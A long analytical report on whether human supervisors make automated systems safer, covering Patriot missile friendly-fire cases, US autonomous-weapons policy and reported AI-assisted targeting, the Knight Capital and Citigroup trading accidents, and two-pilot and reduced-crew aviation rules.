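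Preventing a mistake like shooting down the Tornado depends more on expertise, where progress has been slower. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and now teaches soldiers to question the system's classifications. Hawley's team showed in a trial that crews could train on hard cases with expert instructors. Units bought some of the equipment, but the Army did not adopt the teaching method. By 2017 training was not substantially longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. During tests of new Patriot software, crews facing unfamiliar situations still made errors like those of 2003. Those tests are the best available evidence of whether the reforms worked, and they suggest that requiring a soldier's consent is still a weak check.

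### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists notes. It doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

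The US government told other states in 2018 that the phrase refers to broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so a person need not approve each shot. A commander who switches on an automatic defence for one night in one area, knowing what it will shoot at, could meet this requirement. The human's main role under the directive is therefore to authorise the weapon's use, and the directive leaves open whether anyone will be able to intervene later.

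The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists the directive's other, more concrete requirements, including training that helps operators understand what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators". Patriot would have had difficulty meeting the training requirement in 2003. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that the revised directive still requires commanders and operators to use these weapons with appropriate care and within the law of war.

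Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. It exempts certain human-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks, which is close to what Patriot does. The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review for urgent military need. In 2019 the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. Four years later, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A newer law requires the Pentagon to report and explain any waiver to Congress within 30 days, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

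### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments want a stricter standard, which they usually call meaningful human control. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013 because it thought that a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is not really in control.

In their 2015 primer *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set three conditions for such control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful. Designers must have built and tested the weapon so that people can control it, and the military must have trained those people properly. These conditions don't require a person to approve every shot, and a soldier who launches a homing missile at a tank he has identified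 can meet them.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met the first condition only in part, because they chose to fire but were badly informed, and they did not meet the other two. According to Hawley, the launch at the F/A-18 did not meet even the simplest part of the first condition, a choice to fire, because the officer did not know that his order would launch a missile.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) offer a more abstract version in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Their tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons, such as not killing allies, and to the facts those reasons depend on. Their tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. A weapon could meet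 both conditions with nobody at the console, which makes the theory useful for design but hard for an inspector to check.

Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, treat meaningful human control as one protection among several, alongside limits built into the system and oversight throughout its life. Patriot's history supports that view, because narrower classification criteria would have protected the Tornado no matter how tired or trusting the crew was.

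### Twenty seconds for a target

The best-known allegation that human review had become a formality comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that the military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, were his sources. They said the military had checked a sample of Lavender's output and found it wrong about 10% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

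The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own restrictions.

Outsiders can't fully settle this dispute. Abraham's sources described their own work, but they were few and nobody can question them publicly. In its reply, the military described what the rules require of analysts, but analysts under pressure to find targets may have acted differently. The military's records of how long each review took, what the analyst looked at and how many targets analysts rejected would resolve much of the dispute.

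The length of a review also matters less than its content. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm the work of an analyst who had already spent hours on the file. But if the reviewer only checked that the target was male, the review could not catch a civilian man the system had wrongly marked. At the reported error rate, a list of 37,000 people would contain about 3,700 mistakes, though the military did not necessarily strike everyone on it.

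Early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data listed it as a military facility, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. US forces also reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to help plan about 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, though many people could have been checking targets at once. Extra time would not have saved the school if reviewers had only the same outdated records. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a September hearing warned that AI may produce targets faster than people can verify them.

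### Policy and disputes in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, one of the Pentagon's main AI suppliers, refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets alone. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI signed an agreement under which its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so the agreement could still permit many uses without that approval.

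President Trump then ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive by early September. An official, citing the directive, assured NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That assurance goes further than the directive, which explicitly provides for weapons that need no further human intervention. People disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for a narrower update. Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked in a letter published by his office how the new version would prevent friendly fire. Friendly fire has also occurred since 2003. Fabey, in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, reports that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, and that both aviators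 ejected safely.

Congress has considered putting the standard into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes a Senate committee's defence bill that would require that operators can supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. Operators would have to receive adequate monitoring data, and the system would have to record how it chose its targets. NOTUS objects that the bill doesn't say what human judgment would look like, and these requirements don't guarantee the operator enough time or skill. But an inspector could check for each of them, which isn't possible with "appropriate levels" of human judgment. The bill would also create a record of failures and near misses, which could finally show how often operators prevent a wrongful attack.

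The military is expanding its use of these weapons. In *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that Hegseth announced the command on 30 September. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, she reported on the memo on 2 December.

International talks have moved more slowly. States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any member can block a decision. A group of experts had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to propose elements of an agreement. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution to hold further consultations. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but none was in force by early December of that year. The Congressional Research Service notes that a growing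 number of states want regulation or a ban.

### Whether a human decision matters in itself

Some people would require a human to decide whether to kill, even if the machine made no more mistakes than a person. They have three main arguments.

- **Law.** The laws of war forbid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. No formula exists for weighing one against the other, so many lawyers hold that a person must make the judgement and answer for it.
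- **Dignity.** Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that a machine cannot grasp what it means to take a life. Someone should at least have considered the person who is about to die.
- **Accountability.** The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that when a weapon chooses its own targets, there may be nobody whom we can fairly hold responsible for a war crime. He thought it wrong to wage war on those terms.

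The argument from dignity is the most contested. A person killed by an artillery shell usually gets no individual consideration either, and a civilian whom a more accurate machine would have spared loses their life as well as their dignity. If autonomous weapons did kill fewer civilians, insisting on a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths, and supporters would have to say how many they would accept.

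An operator who has control in name only, however, satisfies none of the three arguments. An officer who checks only that a target is male has not weighed civilian harm and has hardly considered the person. Holding that officer responsible would give the public someone to blame, but would leave out the people who set the pace and chose the system. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility on "the human operator and the chain of command". The Patriot cases suggest that most of it belongs with the people higher up the chain who decide when to use automatic mode, what the computer classifies as a missile and how long crews train.

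The arguments also apply more strongly to some targets than to others. Nobody is aboard a ballistic missile, so shooting one down automatically offends no one's dignity. Hawley accepts that a massed missile attack may need a high level of automation because people could not keep up, and his early work found automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft. A reasonable rule would let the system fire at missiles by itself but require informed human consent for any target that might have people aboard. But the computer would still have to tell missiles from aircraft, and in 2003 it displayed both aircraft to the Patriot crews as missiles. The rule would not have saved either aircraft unless someone could have checked independently.

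## Supervisors of automated trading

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the US brokerage Knight Capital made an average of almost 90,000 unwanted trades every minute, which is about the time a Patriot crew had to overrule its computer. Nobody can check trades one by one at that speed, so financial regulators require automatic limits on what a trading program can do. They also require people to supervise it. Trading systems keep detailed logs, so investigators can often see whether an automatic limit or a person stopped an error, and when.

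### What the rules demand

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from November 2010 and covers brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the rule's requirements. A firm's controls must be designed to stop orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, as well as duplicate orders and orders with an implausible price or size. The rule also gives people duties, but mostly away from the trading screen. The firm must write supervisory procedures and review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that the controls and procedures comply with the rule.

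The EU also requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have people watch the trading in real time, under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU.

| RTS 6 requirement | What the computer does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on price, order value, order volume and number of messages | Blocks or cancels the order | Set the limits |
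| Execution throttle | Switches the system off after a set number of repeated executions | A designated employee switches it back on |
| Real-time monitoring | Raises an alert within five seconds of the event | The trader and independent risk staff watch and respond |
| Kill function | Cancels any or all unexecuted orders at once | Decide when to use it |

The rules set a deadline in seconds only for the computer. Staff must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must act "as soon as possible" after an alert. The monitoring duty applies whenever the firm is sending orders, so it is an operator-presence rule, though it works alongside automatic safeguards.

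In February 2026, the EU's markets authority, ESMA (2026), published a non-binding briefing for national regulators on how to interpret RTS 6. It distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order, from soft blocks, which warn the trader. Hard blocks are mandatory, and a block that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as one. Soft blocks are strongly recommended. ESMA also considers the head of a trading desk unsuitable as the independent monitor, because they are too close to the desk's traders, and an IT department unsuitable because it lacks the powers and tools to challenge them.

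### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router split each customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders for the exchanges. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders even after the parent order was complete.

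In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. Knight intended it to replace Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. No colleague checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of Knight employees 97 emails that referred to the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the fault after the market opened.

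When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. The faulty code turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Senior staff at Knight noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in account 33, which held trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. Their monitoring tool raised no alerts, did not display the account's limit, could not stop orders and lagged when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new trades were coming from.

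Knight had no procedure for when employees should disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old code, Power Peg, was still on those servers, and incoming orders now activated it there too.

Knight's staff noticed the problem at once but took too long to understand it. They could have stopped the losses without knowing the cause by disconnecting the router. But the router carried 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, and disconnecting it would have interrupted genuine customer orders, which may be why staff tried to repair it first.

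By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold another $3.15 billion short, meaning it sold shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up over half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors traded at distorted prices, which helped some and hurt others.

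### What each minute cost

A loss of $460 million in 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The SEC does not say how long the diagnosis took, but staff saw the position growing from the opening, so they spent nearly all of the 45 minutes trying to find and fix the fault. The table shows what stopping sooner would have saved, assuming the positions and losses grew at a steady rate. They probably did not, because the failed repair made the problem worse partway through.

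| Orders stop after | Unwanted positions | Eventual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 5 seconds, the RTS 6 limit for an alert | $12 million | $0.9 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
| 45 minutes, as happened | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

An excellent supervisor who disconnected the router one minute after the opening would have saved Knight about $450 million. An automatic limit would have saved more. Knight had set a $2 million limit for account 33 but had not linked it to any control that could stop orders. If the position had grown at an even pace, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second, and the loss at that point would have been roughly $140,000.

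That calculation slightly overstates how well the limit would have worked. The account also held other trades, so a $2 million cut-off might have halted the router on ordinary days, and Knight would have had to set the limit high enough to allow normal business. But even a $100 million limit would have stopped the orders within about 41 seconds, less time than most people would need to work out which of several systems was at fault.

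### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup's accident began with a typing error, and automatic limits blocked most of the resulting order. Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, which supervises the soundness of large financial firms.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a trading error made on the morning of 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday. A trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. One of the tools for building such an order was unavailable, so the trader entered it directly into Citigroup's order system. The system had separate fields for the dollar value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600,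 so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The trader did check the total, but in a field that depended on an outside price feed, which was also unavailable. Without a price, the software multiplied the quantity by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 were hard blocks and 646 were soft. One soft warning, at the bottom of the list, concerned the value of the whole order, but because of the missing prices it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the list. A final box then showed the value of what remained of the order, about $196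 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the order | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on reaching the trading algorithm's system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

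Automatic controls thus blocked or suspended about 94% of the order by value, but they should have stopped all of it. The hard blocks in London applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, and nothing capped the order as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a cap since 2013, and it was $4 billion by 2022. The FCA concluded that the same control in London would have prevented the incident.

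Two teams were supposed to be monitoring the trading. The desk that normally watched internal orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over at 8:48 to colleagues who usually looked after external clients' orders. Between 8:56:40 and 8:56:46, their system showed 284 alerts about unusually large orders, none of which they escalated. As the market fell, they phoned other trading desks and searched the news for an explanation, without connecting the fall to an order from their own firm. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email about the problem at 9:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

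The trader discovered the mistake after opening a risk screen at 9:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The screen showed a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing quickly, instead of the expected positive exposure of about $1.1 billion. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30, nearly 14 minutes after the selling had started.

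By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe. One European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million per minute of selling.

The trader who made the error also limited the damage, because more than $20 billion of shares might otherwise have gone on sale that day. Neither of the teams employed to watch for errors helped. The trader had time to find the error only because the algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day. If it had traded as fast as Knight's router, 14 minutes would have been far too long.

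The computers raised alerts about as quickly as RTS 6 requires. The failure came afterwards, when the alerts reached people who were covering for another team and busy answering clients' questions about the falling market.

### Safeguards that people weaken

Automatic limits work only if people set them sensibly and leave them on. Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order began. In March 2020, staff raised this threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. At 15%, the system suspended only eight of the mistaken orders. Elsewhere in the firm, traders changed the maximum size on an automated quoting system about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, although only 31 of those changes were increases.

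Traders pay less attention to soft warnings when they are common. In November 2020, another trader on the same type of desk dismissed a pop-up that correctly described a fault in an order, and explained afterwards that traders saw it frequently. That error cost little. ESMA's 2026 briefing recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, for example by requiring the trader to re-enter the order's details. Someone who had to retype the size of a $444 billion order might well have noticed the mistake. The briefing also recommends that repeated soft blocks alert the monitoring staff.

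A human monitor who depends on an automatic safeguard for information cannot be relied on to catch its failure. In January 2021, Citigroup's technicians switched off a check that duplicated one elsewhere, and a software bug disabled several others with it, including the control that detected repeated orders. That May, a single client order started producing about 600 child orders a second. Citigroup's monitoring staff didn't notice, because their alerts came from the disabled control. The exchange, which could see the orders directly, spotted the problem at 2:27 p.m. Citigroup's IT staff stopped it manually by 2:45, after more than a million child orders.

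People can also undo a safeguard that has worked. In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted to move a large holding to the firm, which meant buying and selling about 3.5 million shares of one company at the same closing price. An exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff saw the rejected purchase but not the matching sale, so they split the purchase in two and resubmitted 2 million shares of it with no price limit. This pushed the price up, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when it fell back the next morning. As with Knight's attempted repair, the supervisors caused harm while trying to help.

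ESMA's briefing addresses another weakness that both firms' accidents exposed. ESMA expects firms to apply limits to the parent order and to the running total of its child orders, as well as to each child order. Each of Knight's child orders could look reasonable by itself, but a check that compared their running total with the customer's original order would have caught Power Peg as soon as it traded one share too many.

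### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

A pause can stop a malfunction before anyone knows its cause. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. A large investor had set an algorithm to sell $4.1 billion of E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm adjusted its selling pace to the volume of trading in the market, regardless of price. As other automated traders bought and resold the contracts among themselves, volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster.

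At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. US regulators later concluded that selling pressure had eased during the pause and buyers had become more interested. This is good evidence that the pause helped, though we can't know what would have happened without it.

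A person could not have worked out what was happening in five seconds, but the exchange's safeguard did not require anyone to understand it. At Knight, by contrast, staff kept the router running while they looked for an explanation.

The pause applied only to the futures, and many individual shares kept falling. By then, many trading firms' own systems had also paused automatically so that staff could assess the market before trading again. This protected the firms but removed buyers when others needed to sell. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Separate pauses by individual firms can make a fall worse, whereas pausing the whole market at once gives buyers time to return.

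Automatic stops suit trading better than driving, because a needless five-second halt in trading does very little harm, whereas a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. But stopping is not always enough. When Knight's orders ended, the firm still held billions of dollars of shares that it had to get rid of, and people had to decide how. RTS 6 addresses this problem by requiring firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorder in the market.

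### Comparing monitors with limits

The best test of human monitoring would compare accident rates at firms with similar automatic limits but different numbers or kinds of supervisors. Regulators' reviews cover related ground but do not make that comparison. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money, drawing on their self-assessments, requested data and meetings with some of them. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many applied them on an internal server so that an order breaching a limit could not leave the firm.

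At some firms in the review, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders, or didn't understand the controls well. In some cases, a few employees had to handle a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse. The review doesn't count accidents, so it can't show whether firms with better-informed staff had fewer of them.

Citigroup's internal audits roughly indicate how much one bank relied on people. Auditors tested 19 controls on the London desk's line of business in 2018 and 31 in 2020. Only three were automated in each audit, and the rest were manual. The auditors judged 61% of the controls in the second audit effective, but that figure combines manual and automated controls, so it doesn't show which kind worked better. The Prudential Regulation Authority told firms in August 2020 that automated preventive controls were important. In January 2022,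 three months before the $444 billion order, it criticised Citigroup for not having said how it would measure them against manual ones.

These accidents suggest that automatic limits are better at stopping a fast error and people are better at deciding what to do next. Staff at Knight were present and watching, but they took 45 minutes to stop the faulty trading. At Citigroup, automatic blocks cut a mistaken order by more than half, and two monitoring teams missed what remained. As with car crashes, though, the record largely omits cases where people intervened successfully.

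Limits also miss some errors that monitors could catch. Citigroup's new London cap of $4 billion is almost 70 times the size of the intended trade. An extra zero, making the order $580 million, would not exceed the cap and would probably trigger only warnings. Firms can't set hard limits so low that they block legitimate large trades, so they still need someone to question orders that are permitted but unusual.

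In its briefing, ESMA expects firms to record how often their pre-trade controls trigger. If regulators also collected the time from each alert to the first human response, and what that response changed, they might be able to estimate how many errors human monitors catch that automated limits do not.

### Fines for firms

Regulators penalised the firms for both accidents. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, less than 3% of what it had already lost. It neither admitted nor denied the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the SEC's first under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

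Citigroup's fines were larger than its trading loss. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, a total of £61.6 million after discounts for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

Both British notices accept that the trader's mistake was the immediate cause, but neither is directed at the trader. The FCA based its fine on the revenue that the desks using the order system had earned since May 2013, when New York got the limit that London lacked. In effect, the size of the fine reflected nine years without an automatic safeguard and had little to do with the trader's typing error. Nearly the opposite happened in Tempe, where the operator was convicted and prosecutors found no basis for charging the company.

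This is partly because nobody died in either trading accident, so prosecutors had no homicide to charge. The rules are also addressed to firms, which hold the licences and control the software. The trading logs showed which controls were missing, and it would have been hard to argue that a more careful employee could have adequately replaced them. Firms can still discipline their staff, so an employee may suffer even when the regulator fines the employer.

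One objection to penalising only firms is that shareholders pay while the managers responsible keep their jobs and bonuses. The market access rule is meant to address this by requiring the chief executive to certify the controls personally. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive believed the firm was compliant. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. The reviews behind these signatures had not covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

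## Second pilots and second train crew members

Airline pilots have far more to do than Knight's trading staff or the safety driver in Tempe. They take off, land, talk to air traffic controllers, decide how to get round storms and check each other's work. They also regularly practise handling engine failures, fires and faulty instruments in simulators, which helps prevent the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. For these reasons, requiring two pilots should be the crew requirement most likely to add safety, if any does.

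EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). One flies while the other monitors the flight and usually handles the radio. A second pilot who caught only half of the mistakes the first left uncorrected would halve the number remaining, unless the same thing had misled them both, as happened on Air France Flight 447.

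### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying 315 people from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air-data units began sending false readings. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew got warnings that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast. Two minutes later, the flight-control computers pushed the nose down. Their software could ignore one false spike in the measured angle between the wings and the airflow, but not two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, and it reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall.

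The captain pulled back on his control stick, got no response for almost two seconds, and then recovered after the plane had lost 650 feet. A smaller dive followed less than three minutes later. The dives injured more than 100 people, many of whom were not wearing seat belts. The crew did not know whether the plane would dive again, so they flew by hand to Learmonth, a remote airfield on the coast, and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

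The crew could not prevent the dives, but they very probably prevented a crash, because the autopilot had already disconnected, leaving them to fly the aircraft. Airbus had designed the A330 assuming that pilots would be there to take over.

This was the only dive the flaw caused in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. At that rate, a pilot who flew these aircraft for 15,000 hours would have roughly a 1 in 1,900 chance of encountering it. Nobody could have trained for this fault, so the captain had to rely on general flying skill.

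Three pilots were on board. The first officer was on a scheduled break when the trouble started, and a second officer was sitting in for him, so the captain was never alone. The crew called the first officer back to help.

### How often crews step in

A working group of US regulators, airlines and manufacturers reported in 2013 on observations of more than 9,000 ordinary flights. Pilots had to deal with an equipment malfunction on about one flight in five. NASA researchers led by Jon Holbrook applied that share to the 244 million airline departures between 2007 and 2016 and estimated that crews managed about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident involving human error.

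This is a useful correction to accident records, but it doesn't mean crews prevented 157,000 crashes for each one they helped cause. Many malfunctions are minor, and the count covers all kinds of equipment, not just automation. It also doesn't show how many of these flights would have ended badly with one pilot instead of two. We can't learn that from airliner accident rates either, because nearly all airliners have to carry two pilots.

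### One pilot awake in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps, which is called extended minimum-crew operations. The proposal is meant to reduce the number of extra pilots that long-haul flights often carry so that the crew can rest in turns. European rules already allow a pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. The proposed solo periods would last two to two and a half hours.

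The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Rutten and colleagues compared a crew of two with a lone pilot across events that can happen on a flight, from an engine failure to a violent passenger. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking. The other, in an A350 simulator, tested how crews handled failures.

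| Situation | Both pilots awake in the cockpit | One pilot flying, one asleep |
|---|---|---|
| The flying pilot becomes subtly ill | In an older simulation, the colleague noticed after 90 seconds on average | No available sensor detects this as well as a colleague |
| The flying pilot makes a mistake | The colleague can catch it | The pilot has to check their own work |
| An emergency needs two people | Both can start at once | The sleeper may be groggy for up to 35 minutes |
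| The cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet | Both can put on masks at once | The sleeper has 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand and put on a mask |
| The flying pilot needs the toilet | The colleague takes over | The pilot has to stay strapped in |

A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot fell ill at a random moment, the attendant would discover it after seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as a second pilot took, and might miss subtle signs. Cargo flights may have no attendants.

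The simulator results partly support these worries. Pilots flying alone reported being bored throughout, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. One pilot, dealing with a sick passenger, chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the choice only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together.

More reassuringly, crews handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest as on an ordinary flight. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment didn't test how a lone pilot would handle a fire while a colleague slept. It also had few participants.

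Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that solo cruising is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given details of the systems they planned to build, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. Automation may address some of the hazards. The researchers assumed, for instance, that the new aircraft would automatically avoid other traffic and descend if the cabin lost pressure. But they found no adequate replacement for the second pilot's checking.

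The researchers also expected little financial benefit unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign that this was planned.

### The replies from industry and pilots

The conclusion surprised few people because EASA had already said in January 2025 that cockpits would have to change first (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). That month, the agency also postponed its decision by three years (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). EASA now wants cockpits with systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups (AVweb, *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*). Airbus was expected to continue its research (AFM, *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns*, 2025).

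Pilots' groups welcomed the result. The European Cockpit Association said the idea of single-pilot airliners had stalled for the time being, FLYER reports. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argues that automation can support two pilots but cannot make up for a missing one "without compromising safety", and it doubts that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level. The study doesn't establish that the risks will always be too high, since sensors may improve.

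Pilots, like truck drivers, have jobs to protect, but the pilots have better evidence. The truck unions had little evidence that an operator would prevent crashes, whereas EASA's study identified specific tasks that the second pilot does and automation can't yet do.

### Two people in the cockpit after Germanwings

A second pilot is qualified to fly the aircraft. After a deliberate crash in 2015, EASA recommended having a second person in the cockpit, but that person did not have to be a pilot.

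On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit for a short break. His co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend towards the French Alps. The descent took about ten minutes, and in that time the captain tried to break down the door, which was reinforced against hijackers. All 150 people on board died.

Three days later, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times, as US airlines already did. In practice, a flight attendant came in whenever a pilot left. This offered some protection against another crash of that kind. An attendant could not have landed the aircraft but could have let the captain back in, and Lubitz might not have tried to crash it with someone watching.

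In 2016 EASA relaxed its recommendation to keep two people in the cockpit at all times, letting airlines leave one pilot alone if they had assessed the risks and taken other precautions. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the practice the next year. They argued that it had not made flights safer and had created new risks. It let more people into the cockpit, and the armoured door stayed open longer while people changed places, at moments an attacker could predict.

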